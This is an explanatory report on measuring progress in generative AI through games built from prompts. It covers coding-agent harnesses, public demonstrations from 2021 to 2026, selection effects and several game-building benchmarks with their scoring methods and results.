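# The speed of improvement in generative AI, with games built from a prompt as the test case

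## What it takes to build a game from a prompt, and how improvement is measured

Generative AI models produce text, pictures, sound or computer code in response to a written request, called a prompt. Most of the code comes from large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Developers release new versions every few months, and it is often hard to tell how much better each one is than the last. Games are a convenient test because even a small game combines rules, physics, drawing, sound and controls in one program, and anyone can form an opinion of the result by playing it for a few minutes.

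### From a prompt to a program

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text and code, how a text is likely to continue. As *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains, software first turns the user's prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for short pieces of text. The model then produces new tokens, which the software turns back into text. If the user asked for a game, this text is source code. The choice of each token is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a different game each time.

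In the simplest case, the model writes the whole program in a single reply. The code doesn't run until the reply is complete, so the model gets no feedback about bugs such as a key that does nothing or a player's ship that starts off screen.

A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs, read the results and revise its work in a loop. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, a workspace and instructions. Bolin explains that each time the harness queries the model, the model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. The prompt grows at every step, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so the harness must occasionally replace the history with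 a shorter version.

These loops can be very long. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built 3D browser games from written specifications. A build took about 1,000 model calls on average, and the longest took 14,407. Such a build can still count as one-shot generation, which means producing a finished result from a single request with no follow-up or correction by a person. The agent may correct its own work any number of times.

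Testing and revising a game during the build improves the result a great deal. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models build 200 small browser games in three ways. An AI judge then played each game and checked it against a list of behaviours written by human experts. Games showed 29.7% of the listed behaviours when they came from a single reply, 52.2% when an agent built, ran and inspected its code, and 66.8% when a second agent also played each version and reported the problems. The models were the same in all three cases, so a better game doesn't by itself show that the model is better.

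Even switching from one full harness to another changes the score. *AAAWorld* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which people play generated games and rate each one from 0 to 100 on how much of a commercial game's quality it reaches. It calls this rating Reference Attainment (RA). On 15 of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 40.5 to 46.7 across five harnesses, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 32.0 to 41.9.

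### The parts of a simple game

Suppose the prompt is "Make a browser game where I steer a spaceship and shoot the rocks that drift towards me." This follows the pattern of *Asteroids*, which Atari released in 1979. In that game, the player turns the ship, fires its engine and shoots. Large rocks break into smaller, faster ones, and anything that leaves one edge of the screen comes back at the opposite edge. The prompt doesn't mention the engine, the breaking rocks or the screen edges, so the model has to supply those rules.

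MDN's *Anatomy of a video game*, a guide for web developers, describes every game as a cycle. The game presents a situation, accepts the player's input, interprets it as an action, calculates the new situation and starts again, until the player wins, loses or leaves. An action game usually repeats this cycle once per frame, each time the screen redraws. On a screen that redraws 60 times a second, each cycle must finish within about 16.5 milliseconds.

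The game described in the prompt needs at least the following parts. Each can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss when reading the code.

| Part | What the code has to do | A fault that a player would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | Store the position, speed and direction of the ship, rocks and bullets, with the score and lives | Old bullets stay in memory and the game slows down after several minutes |
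| Input | Turn key presses into rotation, thrust and fire | The ship keeps turning after the player lets go |
| Update | Move each object by its speed multiplied by the time since the last frame | The code ignores the elapsed time, so the game runs twice as fast on a 120 Hz screen |
| Drawing | Clear the screen and draw every object in its new place | Dark rocks vanish against a dark background |
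| Collision | Test whether two objects overlap, then split the rock or take a life | Bullets pass through small rocks |
| Scoring | Add points and show the total | The total on the screen lags behind the real one |
| Ending | Stop play when the last life goes | Lives run out and play continues |
| Sound | Play an effect for each shot and explosion | Rapid fire turns into a harsh buzz |
| Restart | Return every stored value to its starting point | The second game opens with a rock on top of the ship |

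The collision test shows how correct code can still make a bad game. If the program treats each object as a circle with centre (x, y) and radius r, two objects overlap when

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² < (r₁ + r₂)².

The formula is right, but the program can still miss a hit. At 60 frames a second, a bullet that travels at 900 pixels a second moves 15 pixels between frames. A rock 10 pixels wide can sit entirely between two consecutive positions of the bullet, so the program never finds an overlap. A unit test, a short piece of code that calls one function and checks the answer, would probably put a bullet on top of a rock, get the right answer and pass.

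*PlayCoder* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of *Flappy Bird* written by GPT-4o-mini, a model several generations old. In the game, the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The program ran without errors, but the bird flew straight through the pipes and the game never ended. Because the pipes appear at random heights, writing unit tests for every case is impractical.

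More capable agents have had similar trouble. An engineer at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program to make retro games. A lone agent produced something that looked about right at first. But when the engineer pressed play, the characters appeared on the screen and did not respond to input, because the link between their definitions and the running game was broken. The same model produced a working version in a larger harness, where one agent planned and another clicked through the program and reported bugs. The character could still get stuck behind a wall, and the run cost more than 20 times as much as the lone agent's.

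Human developers miss such things too. In the original *Asteroids*, the player could shoot across the edge of the screen, but enemy saucers could not aim across it. Players learned to wait near the edge and collect points almost without risk. Arcade operators complained about lost income, and Atari had to issue a corrected chip.

### What a machine can check

A generated game can succeed in four ways: it can run, follow the rules in the request, look and sound good, and be fun. Automatic checks are strongest for the first of these and get weaker for each one after it.

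Testing whether a game runs is the easy part of evaluating it. In *AAAWorld*, an agent opens each game in a browser and checks that the page loads, the program starts, a drawing area appears, the picture is not blank, the player can get into the game, and no error blocks play. A game that fails any of these checks scores zero.

Rules take more work to check, since every agent organises its code differently and no single test fits all the games. Bai and colleagues fix the list of requirements before looking at any game, then write separate tests for each game. For example, checking that an attack begins with a pause of a certain length may require different tests in different programs. The alternative is to let an AI player try the game, which works nearly as well as using a person for rules that a player can observe. The judge that Huang and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on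 87.9% of items, while the humans agreed with one another on 91.4%.

Such checks can only partly assess a game's looks and sound. Software can measure the frame rate or detect a blank screen, and an AI judge can compare two recordings. Bai and colleagues compare recordings this way, but theirs are short and silent, so the judge can't assess sound. There is some evidence that agents are also better at implementing a game's rules than at polishing it. In *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), a set of 140 tasks in a real game engine, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55% on core mechanics and 39% on depth of content.

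Players have to judge whether a game is fun, and their opinions can differ sharply from the test results. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the functional tests, at 59.8 and 59.4 out of 100. They then asked people to play pairs of games without knowing which model had built which, and to vote for the better one. From the votes, they estimated that Astra would beat an average opponent 69% of the time and Kimi K3 would do so 26% of the time.

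*AAAWorld* supports this with far more games. Besides the six start-up checks, it has a 41-item checklist that includes whether keys respond, the score updates and the game restarts cleanly. Across 979 playable games, the average score was 85 out of 100 on the checklist and 40 from players. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.174, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the 715 games that scored at least 80 on the checklist, it was 0.025. These figures leave out the games that failed to start, which automatic checks are best at catching. The checklist is therefore more useful than the correlation suggests, but mainly as a filter for broken games.

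An AI reviewer trained on human ratings can match players' scores more closely than a larger model does, yet rank games no better. *AAAWorld* showed recordings of play to GPT-6 Astra, whose scores missed the players' typical rating by about 25 points on average. It also trained a smaller model on such ratings, which missed by about 7 points. Both models ranked the games poorly, with rank correlations of 0.381 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.383 for the smaller model.

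The human ratings in *AAAWorld* are also limited by short play sessions, half of which lasted 73 seconds or less. A player can notice bad steering in that time, but can't learn whether a game is still enjoyable after an hour.

### Writing code or generating pictures

The models described so far write a program. A world model instead generates a playable scene picture by picture in response to the player's controls, with no game code. *AAAWorld* mentions GameNGen, which simulates a game with the kind of model used to generate images, and Genie, which learned what a player's actions do from videos with no record of the controls. A tester of such a game can check only the pictures, whereas a program for *Asteroids* stores the score as a number that a test can read.

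### Measures of improvement

The natural way to measure improvement is to compare model generations, which are numbered releases in a developer's line of models, such as Claude Opus 5 and its successor Opus 5.5. Comparing their scores on the same benchmark works until the benchmark becomes too easy.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. The study covered 60 widely used benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that the study found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Saturation was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. One saturated benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects. Several models now score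 above 90 on it, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did not report a score, though developers may omit a result for reasons other than saturation.

Saturation can make steady progress look like a slowdown. A model whose score rises from 96% to 98% has halved its errors, but on a chart the gain looks trivial next to an earlier jump from 40% to 70%.

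Some quantities have no ceiling, and for these researchers often give a doubling time, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity becomes twice as large. One example is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. If the quantity starts at N0 and its doubling time is d, then after time t it is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d).

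Suppose a model can handle tasks of one hour and the doubling time is four months. A year contains three doublings, so after 12 months the model's successors could handle tasks of 1 × 2^(12/4) = 8 hours. With a doubling time of six months, the result would be 4 hours. This calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same, which needs checking against the data each time.

### Best and typical results

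A model's results vary by chance from run to run, so it matters which of them a score describes. Agents' results may vary more. Agents work over many turns and adapt to intermediate results, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

A common measure is pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A developer's glossary entry, *pass@k*, gives the example of a model that solves 30% of tasks with one attempt and 80% with ten. If every task had the same 30% chance, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time, so a figure of 80% means that some tasks are much harder for the model than others. Peng and colleagues use a similar measure for games, Play@3, which counts a success if any one of three attempts is playable from start to finish, so someone who makes a single request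 should expect a lower success rate. Public demonstrations have the same problem to a greater degree, because the person who posts a game has chosen it and may not say how many others there were.

Reliability can also account for much of the difference between two generations. On the 30 easiest tasks in *AAAWorld*, players' ratings averaged 29.2 for Opus 5 and 40.9 for Opus 5.5. Seven of the Opus 5 games failed the start-up checks and counted as zero, while all 30 from Opus 5.5 passed. The 23 Opus 5 games that worked averaged about 38, though that figure would be inflated if the failures fell on the harder tasks. The gap was also small on the 40 medium tasks, where every Opus 5 game started, at 35.2 against 39.0. Working games improved modestly, but someone who gave each model one try at an easy task would quite often have seen a game from Opus 5.5 and a blank screen or an error from Opus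 5.

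## Demonstrations: games made from prompts, 2021 to 2026

People have demonstrated games made by language models since at least 2021. These demonstrations cover a longer period than most benchmarks, and anyone with a browser can play many of the recent games. The record is uneven, though, because the requests, the tools and the number of attempts changed along with the models.

The table gives the date of each demonstration, which can be some months after the model's release. Opus and Fable are two lines of Anthropic's Claude models, and Fable is the more expensive one.

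| Date | Model | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Codex | A small space game, one instruction at a time | Worked, with a person directing each step |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT and an early GPT-4 | A 3D chase game from one request | Only GPT-4's enemy and defender moved |
| Mid-2025 | Claude | *Asteroids* in five prompts | Playable after one bug fix |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | A space game in OpenAI's gallery | Polished, but very hard to reproduce |
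| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | The same prompt | Simpler and weaker |
| June 2026 | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | A fighting game that a child designed | Worked, but dull after a couple of minutes |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | *Minecraft* from one prompt | Endless world with 15 types of landscape |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | A raccoon heist from one prompt | Complete but boring |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | The same prompt | A better game with one glaring visual fault |
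| October 2026 | Opus 5.5 | A spot-the-difference game from one prompt | Enjoyable at the first attempt |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Informal trials | Complete games, less fun than Opus 5.5's |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | The child's fighting game, overnight | Twelve stages that the family enjoyed |

### From single instructions to whole games

In August 2021, OpenAI demonstrated Codex, a model related to GPT-3 and trained further on public code. A person built a small space game by typing short instructions, such as to add a picture of a rocket and then to let the arrow keys move it. After each instruction, Codex wrote a few lines of JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The person still did the design and testing, looking at each result and choosing the next step.

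By March 2023, a single request could produce a working 3D game. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave ChatGPT and an early version of GPT-4 the same request. It described a player, an enemy that chases the player, a defender that tries to block the enemy, and moving cubes as obstacles. GPT-4's program worked, and its defender moved between the enemy and the player. In ChatGPT's version, the enemy and the defender stood still. The comparison is unusually direct for its time, but one published result per model can't show how often each would have succeeded. The request also stated the rules, so neither model had to invent a game.

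OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with a gallery of programs the model had generated from short prompts. The gallery included a polished space game that later proved very hard to reproduce. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month. Simon Willison, a programmer who tries out new models on his blog, regards these two releases as the point when coding agents became reliable enough for his daily work. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) places the inflection point for games later, in the autumn of 2026.

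The models of summer 2026 could produce much larger games than earlier models. In late July and early August, users of Claude Opus 5 posted games including a shooter, a kart racer and a submarine game. Kobsik (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI from rough color blocks*, explains that these games need no picture files. The model writes code that calculates each shape and surface while the game runs, usually with Three.js, a library for drawing 3D graphics in a browser. A whole game can fit in one HTML file, the basic file of a web page.

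Rebuilding *Minecraft* from a single prompt became a popular informal test. Pankaj Kumar used Opus 5 and 25 million tokens to build a version with an endless world, 15 types of landscape and both survival and creative modes. Another user compared a scene Claude 4 Opus had made a year earlier with a new one from Opus 5. The older scene was drawn in flat blocks of colour, while the new one showed a car on a dirt road with mud tracks, plants and layered lighting, although the user had asked for no textures.

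That pair of pictures shows an obvious difference, but only in how a scene looks. Kobsik also warns that these tests have no standard tasks, no rating scale and no control over the number of attempts. Cases in which one person repeated a similar job with a newer model are more useful, because at least the judge and the purpose stay the same.

### The same person with a newer model

In August 2026, the journalist Lance Ulanoff wrote in the TechRadar article *A year ago, it took Claude AI and me hours to build* that an *Asteroids* clone had taken hours of back-and-forth with Claude more than a year before. A clone of *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, had now taken five minutes.

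Ulanoff's original TechRadar article about the *Asteroids* clone, *What a blast! This AI built an Asteroids remake in five minutes*, gives a different time for Claude, less than five minutes. Ulanoff used five prompts. The first didn't mention scores or levels, and the game had neither. The second added them, but the program crashed when starting the next level. Ulanoff pasted in the error message and Claude fixed the fault. The last two prompts made later levels harder and added an alien ship.

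The two times may measure different things. Claude could have spent five minutes writing code, while Ulanoff spent hours playing each version and collecting suggestions from colleagues. The two articles don't show that the time needed for the job fell from hours to minutes.

*Breakout* is also the simpler game, and it was already quick to make with older models. Tom's Hardware's *Grok 3 used to clone Breakout game* reports that Dave Plummer, creator of the Windows Task Manager, got a clone from xAI's Grok 3 with a few prompts. *Building a Breakout clone with Claude* (2025) describes a couple of hours' work on the same game in July 2025, but this was done in front of the television and included adding new ideas, such as a power-up that puts several balls in play. *AI-coding a decent asteroids game* (2025), from the following month, reports a playable game after nine prompts. For games this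 small, the time seems to depend mostly on how long the person keeps asking for changes.

The fighting game in the table is a better comparison, since the goal was the same both times. Lex Toumbourou's nephew had drawn five heroes from the family, twelve bosses and an outline of a story, and wanted a game for his birthday. *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes a first version from June 2026, made mostly with the coding agent Claude Code, the models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a ready-made template for side-scrolling games. It worked but wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes.

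In November, Toumbourou got early access to Fable 5.2, gave it one long prompt before going to bed, and found a finished game in the morning. The game had cutscenes, crates to smash and an ending, none of which the prompt had asked for. The agent had replaced most of the old code and generated about 175 images and 140 audio clips. It had written a bot that played through all twelve stages, and checked screenshots of them for problems. The nephew said the game was exactly as he had imagined, and the whole family played it.

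Several things besides the model could have contributed to this:

- The November prompt asked for as much fun as possible and named two models to follow, the *Ninja Turtles* arcade games and *Streets of Rage*.
- The agent had access to an image generator from OpenAI and a sound generator from ElevenLabs, and permission to use anything it found online.
- It could work all night without waiting for anyone.
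- It started from the June project, which already included some of the villains, and from scans of the drawings.

The template and the old code can't explain much, because the agent threw most of the code away. The other three differences are harder to rule out, because the June version might have been much better after a night of work with the same tools and instructions. The game also improved after the one-shot version, as the family asked for a stronger special move for one hero, a new one for another, and then a series of relatives to unlock. Toumbourou thought unlocking characters was the best part.

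Willison's games are documented in the most detail, because he publishes his prompts and often the full logs. On 5 August 2026 he gave Fable 5 a description GPT-3 had written in 2022 of an imaginary game about thieving raccoons, along with a matching picture from an early image generator. He asked for a 3D browser game that was fun and worked on phones, told the agent to make every design decision itself, and gave it access to an image model for textures. *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the full prompt.

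Fable 5 tested its work thoroughly. Its screenshots at phone size showed that the raccoon was invisible on narrow screens, and it corrected this. It also found that the stars on the victory screen blocked the button for the next level. But the game was very easy, and a player who had collected everything in the yard could only wait for dawn. The other members of the raccoon gang had no role in play. Willison thought the game was mediocre but an impressive start from one prompt.

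Two days later Willison gave the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode in which OpenAI's model hands parts of the job to additional agents. Willison (2026) reports in *Moonlight & Mayhem* that it produced a much better game, in which the player rescues two raccoons from a museum and stacks them up to steal a golden sardine. Each raccoon also had a boulder-sized eyeball floating over its head. The agent missed this in the screenshots it looked at during the build, but fixed it when Willison pointed it out. The comparison changes the harness as well as the model, and it covers only one run of each.

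The logged run took 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at OpenAI's normal prices. The model wrote only 148,000 tokens but read more than 33 million, nearly all of them repeats of earlier text in the growing prompt. This rereading helps explain the very large token counts in such builds, and probably accounts for most of the 25 million tokens used for Kumar's *Minecraft* clone.

Willison (2026) used two Anthropic models to make *Battle Drones*, a strategy game in which two armies of drones fight over territory. He describes the first version, which Fable 5 made in July, as crude 2D graphics and gameplay that wasn't fun. In October he asked Opus 5.5 to massively improve both. The new version had five more maps and looked like a real game, but he still got bored quickly. He then told Opus 5.5 that the game wasn't fun enough and asked it to make it "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours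 testing new features and rebalancing the game, and Willison found the result deeply entertaining.

So the new model did not make the game fun until Willison asked for fun and let the agent run for half a day. He doesn't report giving Fable 5 a similar run with this game. But his August prompt had told Fable 5 to make sure the raccoon game was fun, and it wasn't. Both the model and the long round of testing probably mattered, though we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

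*Tree Appreciator* removes some of these doubts. Willison typed a two-sentence prompt into Claude's ordinary chat page, without the coding agent, and asked for a game about noticing differences between two computer-generated trees. Opus 5.5 produced it in one go, with no older version to build on and no 12-hour run. The game has a collection of completed trees and a style that Willison found charming. It is also much less ambitious than a heist or war game, and so easier to get right.

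### Can models make games that are fun?

In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) concludes that models can now make enjoyable games with very little guidance. He had made four that he liked by vibe coding, which means describing the software he wanted without reading the code. He credits Opus 5.5 with better 3D modelling, music and, most importantly, game design. He says GPT-6 Astra can certainly build a game, but its games are not quite as much fun. He notes that his comparison was not exhaustive and expects OpenAI to catch up by the end of the year.

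One reason to take this seriously is that Willison had recently held the opposite view. In August he wrote that designing fun games was still a uniquely human skill, and he repeated the point in a talk in late September. He had also published games that he found dull, so the games in his October posts weren't a few successes picked from many unpublished failures. By late November, other people at two conferences had shown him games that seemed worthwhile to him.

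He was judging his own games, which weakens the evidence. People who choose the theme, ask for changes and watch the game improve may enjoy it more than a stranger would. Toumbourou's nephew had even more reason to be pleased, since he and his family were the heroes. A free game can also be fun for an afternoon and still be much worse than a commercial one. The players in *AAAWorld*, who had no part in making the games, rated Opus 5.5's well below commercial ones, though they too generally preferred them to GPT-6 Astra's.

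### Picking the best result

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gallery included a space game with polished graphics, working gameplay and bearable sound, which came from an open-ended prompt of three sentences. A programmer who gives a very similar request to every new model then tried OpenAI's prompt several dozen times, on several models and with various settings, and got nothing comparable. GPT-5.1 reliably produced a clone of *Asteroids*, often with one or two glaring faults, very poor sound and a couple of enemy ships that barely functioned.

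In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and replaced the gallery with new results from the same prompts. The new space game was much simpler and weaker than the old one, and close to what the programmer had been getting from GPT-5 and other models. Comparing the two galleries would have suggested that the newer model was worse.

OpenAI may have picked the best of a large number of results. If each attempt has a probability p of producing an outstanding game, the probability of getting at least one in n attempts is

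1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 1%. A company that makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of finding an outstanding game to publish. A user who makes 36 attempts has a 70% chance of never seeing one. The programmer's failures therefore show that such games were rare, but don't rule out selection from a few hundred attempts. The programmer thought even a few hundred was too few, and guessed that it would take more than a thousand. OpenAI may instead have used a version of the model or settings that the public did not have.

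Selection also happens without anyone intending it. When thousands of people try a new model, the best games spread and the broken ones go unshared, so a model looks better when more people try it. If the quality of games from one model follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 games will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Only a limited group of testers could use Codex in 2021, whereas anyone can now post a game made with Claude. Some of the apparent improvement in the best public demonstrations must come from this growth in the number of people making games.

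A collection that includes failures gives a better idea of the typical result. *Vibe Coded Games Experiments* (Sweigart, 2026), published in July, collects games that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in various programming languages. Some worked decently, some were rough and some failed completely. Sweigart wouldn't have paid 99 cents for any of them. The first version of Toumbourou's fighting game, made partly with the same model, appeared within weeks of the collection and also worked without being much fun.

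Opus 5.5 seems to have raised the typical result as well as the best one. On the easy tasks in *AAAWorld*, its games started more reliably than those of Opus 5, and nobody chose those games for their quality. Toumbourou also did not pick the overnight build from several attempts, as far as the account shows. But other people had early access too, and those whose ambitious projects failed had less reason to write about them.

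### Familiar games

Many demonstrations are copies of famous games. Sweigart's successes included *Asteroids*, *Snake*, *Tetris*, *Space Invaders* and solitaire. The more elaborate games of summer 2026 were often based on well-known games too. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) noted that many of the demos on social media resembled *Call of Duty* or *Counter-Strike*.

A good copy of *Snake* or *Asteroids* is weaker evidence of ability because both games are standard exercises for beginners, and the web is full of tutorials that explain them line by line and give the complete code. A model trained on these tutorials can produce a good copy by following a pattern that appeared in them many times. Ulanoff's first prompt for *Asteroids* didn't specify how the rocks should look or how the ship should move when its engine fires. Claude got both right, and Ulanoff concluded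 that it must already have known the game.

*I asked AI to recreate my classic 1980s platform game*, written by another TechRadar journalist at about the same time, describes how Claude made a playable *Space Invaders* within minutes but failed to recreate *Sprog!*, a caveman game the journalist had written in the 1980s and published in a computer magazine. He gave Claude screenshots and a description of the rules, but the result looked nothing like the original and was essentially unplayable, even after several corrections.

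Besides unfamiliarity, the graphics were probably a problem. Claude was drawing with simple blocks, which made it nearly impossible to match a caveman designed pixel by pixel, while *Space Invaders* is easy to recognise even in a crude version. The type of game wasn't the obstacle, since a colleague had just made something in the style of *Super Mario* with the same tool.

One reply to the worry about copying is to ask for games that don't exist yet. The programmer who tested OpenAI's space game argued similarly that a game needs new rules, or a new way of using old ones, to impress a player, and that following a template brings little reward. The model also has to anticipate what players will do and what will annoy them. In the programmer's trial, three companies' models each wrote a basic dungeon game from a design document. Gemini's version required the player to press Enter after every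 move, a failure of judgement that no tutorial would have corrected.

Christoph Salge tried the same approach in November 2026 with a game he had designed as a student in 2005 but never built. In it, an alien who has crashed on prehistoric Earth must teach people enough technology to repair the spaceship. Salge (2026) reports in *Escape from Earth* that Opus 5.5 turned the three-page concept into a playable game in 17 minutes, with all the features in the document. The game was too easy and had little conflict. A second version took 10 minutes. For a third, Salge and Claude first wrote a longer design document, and Claude then took another 30 minutes to build what Salge called a respectable browser game.

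The training data could not have included a tutorial for *Escape from Earth*, but games about guiding a people through the history of technology are common, and Claude could draw on those. *Tree Appreciator* is likewise a new version of an old puzzle. The games still have some value as evidence, since most human designers also recombine familiar parts, but a new title or setting doesn't guarantee a new problem.

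Familiarity also explains a model's success better than it explains improvement from one model to the next. Tutorials for *Asteroids* were on the web long before Codex, and every model in the table could have learned from them, so if results on the same request improve, something else must have changed. Requests that have become popular are an exception. Once thousands of people have posted *Minecraft* clones along with the code, later models may learn from those clones, and developers have a reason to prepare their models for a test they know the public will run.

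The tests now have to change, at least for Claude. *Claude Can No Longer Produce A 'Recreation' Of Existing Games* (Parker, 2026) reported that Anthropic introduced a rule in late October 2026 against recreating specific existing games, even under a new name. *Software Is Dead—Unless Anthropic Says Otherwise* (Hawking, 2026) adds that Claude may still build original games, games within a genre and games from a user's own designs. This news led Salge to try an unbuilt idea. The rule should make future demonstrations more informative about design, but it will also make them harder to compare with earlier clones.

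### Simple and complex engines

A model's performance also depends on the software the game has to run in. At a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Awiszus, Dockhorn and colleagues tried to make complete games within a day with as little human input as possible (*A Game in a Day*). They had Claude propose ideas on the theme of islands and choose one, a game in which the player is a sinking volcanic island and must get the inhabitants to safety. A person then played each version and commented on it, and Claude chose what to improve next.

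They first used PICO-8, which imitates an old game console with simple graphics and keeps the whole game in one script. Claude's first version showed the island, the people and the rising danger, but the cursor didn't work and nobody could play it. After ten rounds and about two hours, the game was playable and at times engaging.

They then started again from the same description in Godot, a full game engine that professional developers use. With the same time and effort, the result was much worse. Awiszus and colleagues suggest this was partly because Godot's detailed graphics make the task harder and raise the player's expectations. The other reason they suggest is that a Godot project consists of many connected files, which took up more of the limited text the model could handle at once and made each reply slower.

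This was one game with one attempt in each engine, and the researchers deliberately chose tools they didn't know well. Still, the same group's other results fit the explanation. GPT-4o needed 30 queries and about three hours to imitate a recent PICO-8 game that combines *Asteroids* with a rule that time slows when the player does nothing. The copy looked right but needed work on its rules and balance. Gemini 2.5 Flash took about an hour to produce a working toy in which players push shapes around with their hands in front of a webcam. A person had made all the design decisions for the toy, and the code only had to implement them.

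Most of the successful games of 2026 avoid the harder setting. Willison's four October games, Salge's game and the Opus 5 demonstrations all run in a browser, and many of them fit in a single file. Agents made 321 sets of changes to *Battle Drones* and the game kept working, which is some evidence that the number of files matters less than it did. But it is still a browser game, built with tools that have a lot of example code in models' training data. Opus 4.7's modest scores in *GameCraft-Bench*, where every game has to run in a full engine, are a better guide to how much difficulty remains.

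## Benchmarks of game building

Benchmarks avoid some of the problems with demonstrations, because every model gets the same requests and the testers count the failures. Researchers published at least fifteen benchmarks of game building between September 2025 and November 2026. In most of them, software or an AI judge scores the games, which is much cheaper than paying people to play.

### Games written without a test run

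*V-GameGym* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 models on 2,219 small games in Pygame, a Python library for simple 2D games. Each model wrote a program from a description without being able to run it. AI judges gave the code, the screenshots and a short video separate scores from 0 to 100, and the final score is the average of the three.

GPT-5 had the highest final score, 45.0, which is the average of its scores for code (96.6), screenshots (17.6) and video (20.7). o3, an older OpenAI model, solved the most games, 1,092 or 49%, while GPT-5 solved 47%. These counts equal the number of games that scored at least 40 out of 100, so a game could count as solved with a low score. Only 83 of GPT-5's games scored 80 or more.

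The scores are also weak evidence that a person could play the games. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to turn existing games into demonstrations that run by themselves for about ten seconds, and then to write the descriptions from those demonstrations. A model could score well without getting the controls right.

*Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked games against individual rules. It used detailed specifications for 15 kinds of game, including *Snake*, *Tetris* and a small farming game, and for nine variants of each, with one main change to the rules or design. Models wrote the program in four files, again without running it. Software checked whether the game ran, and an AI judge compared its behaviour with the specification. That comparison counts for half of the overall score. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of 14 models on the 15 basic games, with 77.3 out of 100.

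The most common weaknesses were in the rules and endings. Models averaged 80.8 for including the right objects and stored values, but 45.7 for rules and 44.1 for goals and endings. Of the 630 programs written for the basic games, 387 passed every check of whether they ran, but 87 of these scored below 60 for following the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.3 for running and 58.4 for following the specification.

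The variants help show whether models are copying, because a model that could only reproduce familiar games should do worse when the rules change. Cai and colleagues compared six models on all 15 kinds of game. The models scored lower on the variants than on the basic game in 47 of the 90 comparisons and higher in 43, with a median drop of 2.3 points. This suggests that the models weren't just repeating a memorised program. However, the basic versions already had some unusual rules, so the test doesn't show how much better the models would do on the ordinary *Snake*.

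In another experiment, three models scored 50.6 on average with a minimal description and 68.6 with the detailed specification. Part of this gain comes from the scoring method. The judge used the full specification both times, so models given the minimal description lost points for rules they had no way of knowing.

### Work in a game engine

A full engine such as Godot adds scene files, pictures and animations to the code. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has 333 tasks made from Godot tutorials. In each task, the agent must make a particular change to an existing project, such as adding a walking animation from a sheet of drawings. The reference solutions change an average of 114 lines across five files. Fixed tests inside the engine check the result, for example by detecting which animation is playing, so the benchmark doesn't need an AI judge.

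The best agent solved 53.8% of the tasks. Agents had the most trouble with graphics, with an average success rate of 33.0% on 2D graphics and animation, compared with 51.4% on game logic. They did better when they could see pictures or video of the project, which raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 41.1% to 52.0%.

*GameCraft-Bench* requires an agent to build a complete Godot game for each task and submit recordings of key presses and mouse movements that show the game in action. Software replays these inputs, and an AI judge scores the resulting video. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 41.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 39.5. Opus 4.7's lowest category score was 36.9, for art and presentation.

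The scoring rules partly explain these low totals. Content and art each count for 35% of the score, while mechanics, the agents' strongest area, count for 15%. Full marks require work good enough to publish. A model can also lose nearly all its points by failing to supply usable recordings of its games. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 2.2 largely because it often did this, even for games that launched.

*SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has 247 tasks made from 41 finished Godot games. Agents build a game from a short brief or a full design, complete a half-finished one, repair faults, or move a game to Unity, another engine. They have to label the important parts of their game, including the player, the hazards and the health value, in a standard way so that the same tests can run on games with very different code. For example, a test can put the player on a spike and check that health falls.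 The software also runs the game with no input, and if the player still reaches the goal, the agent gets no credit for that test.

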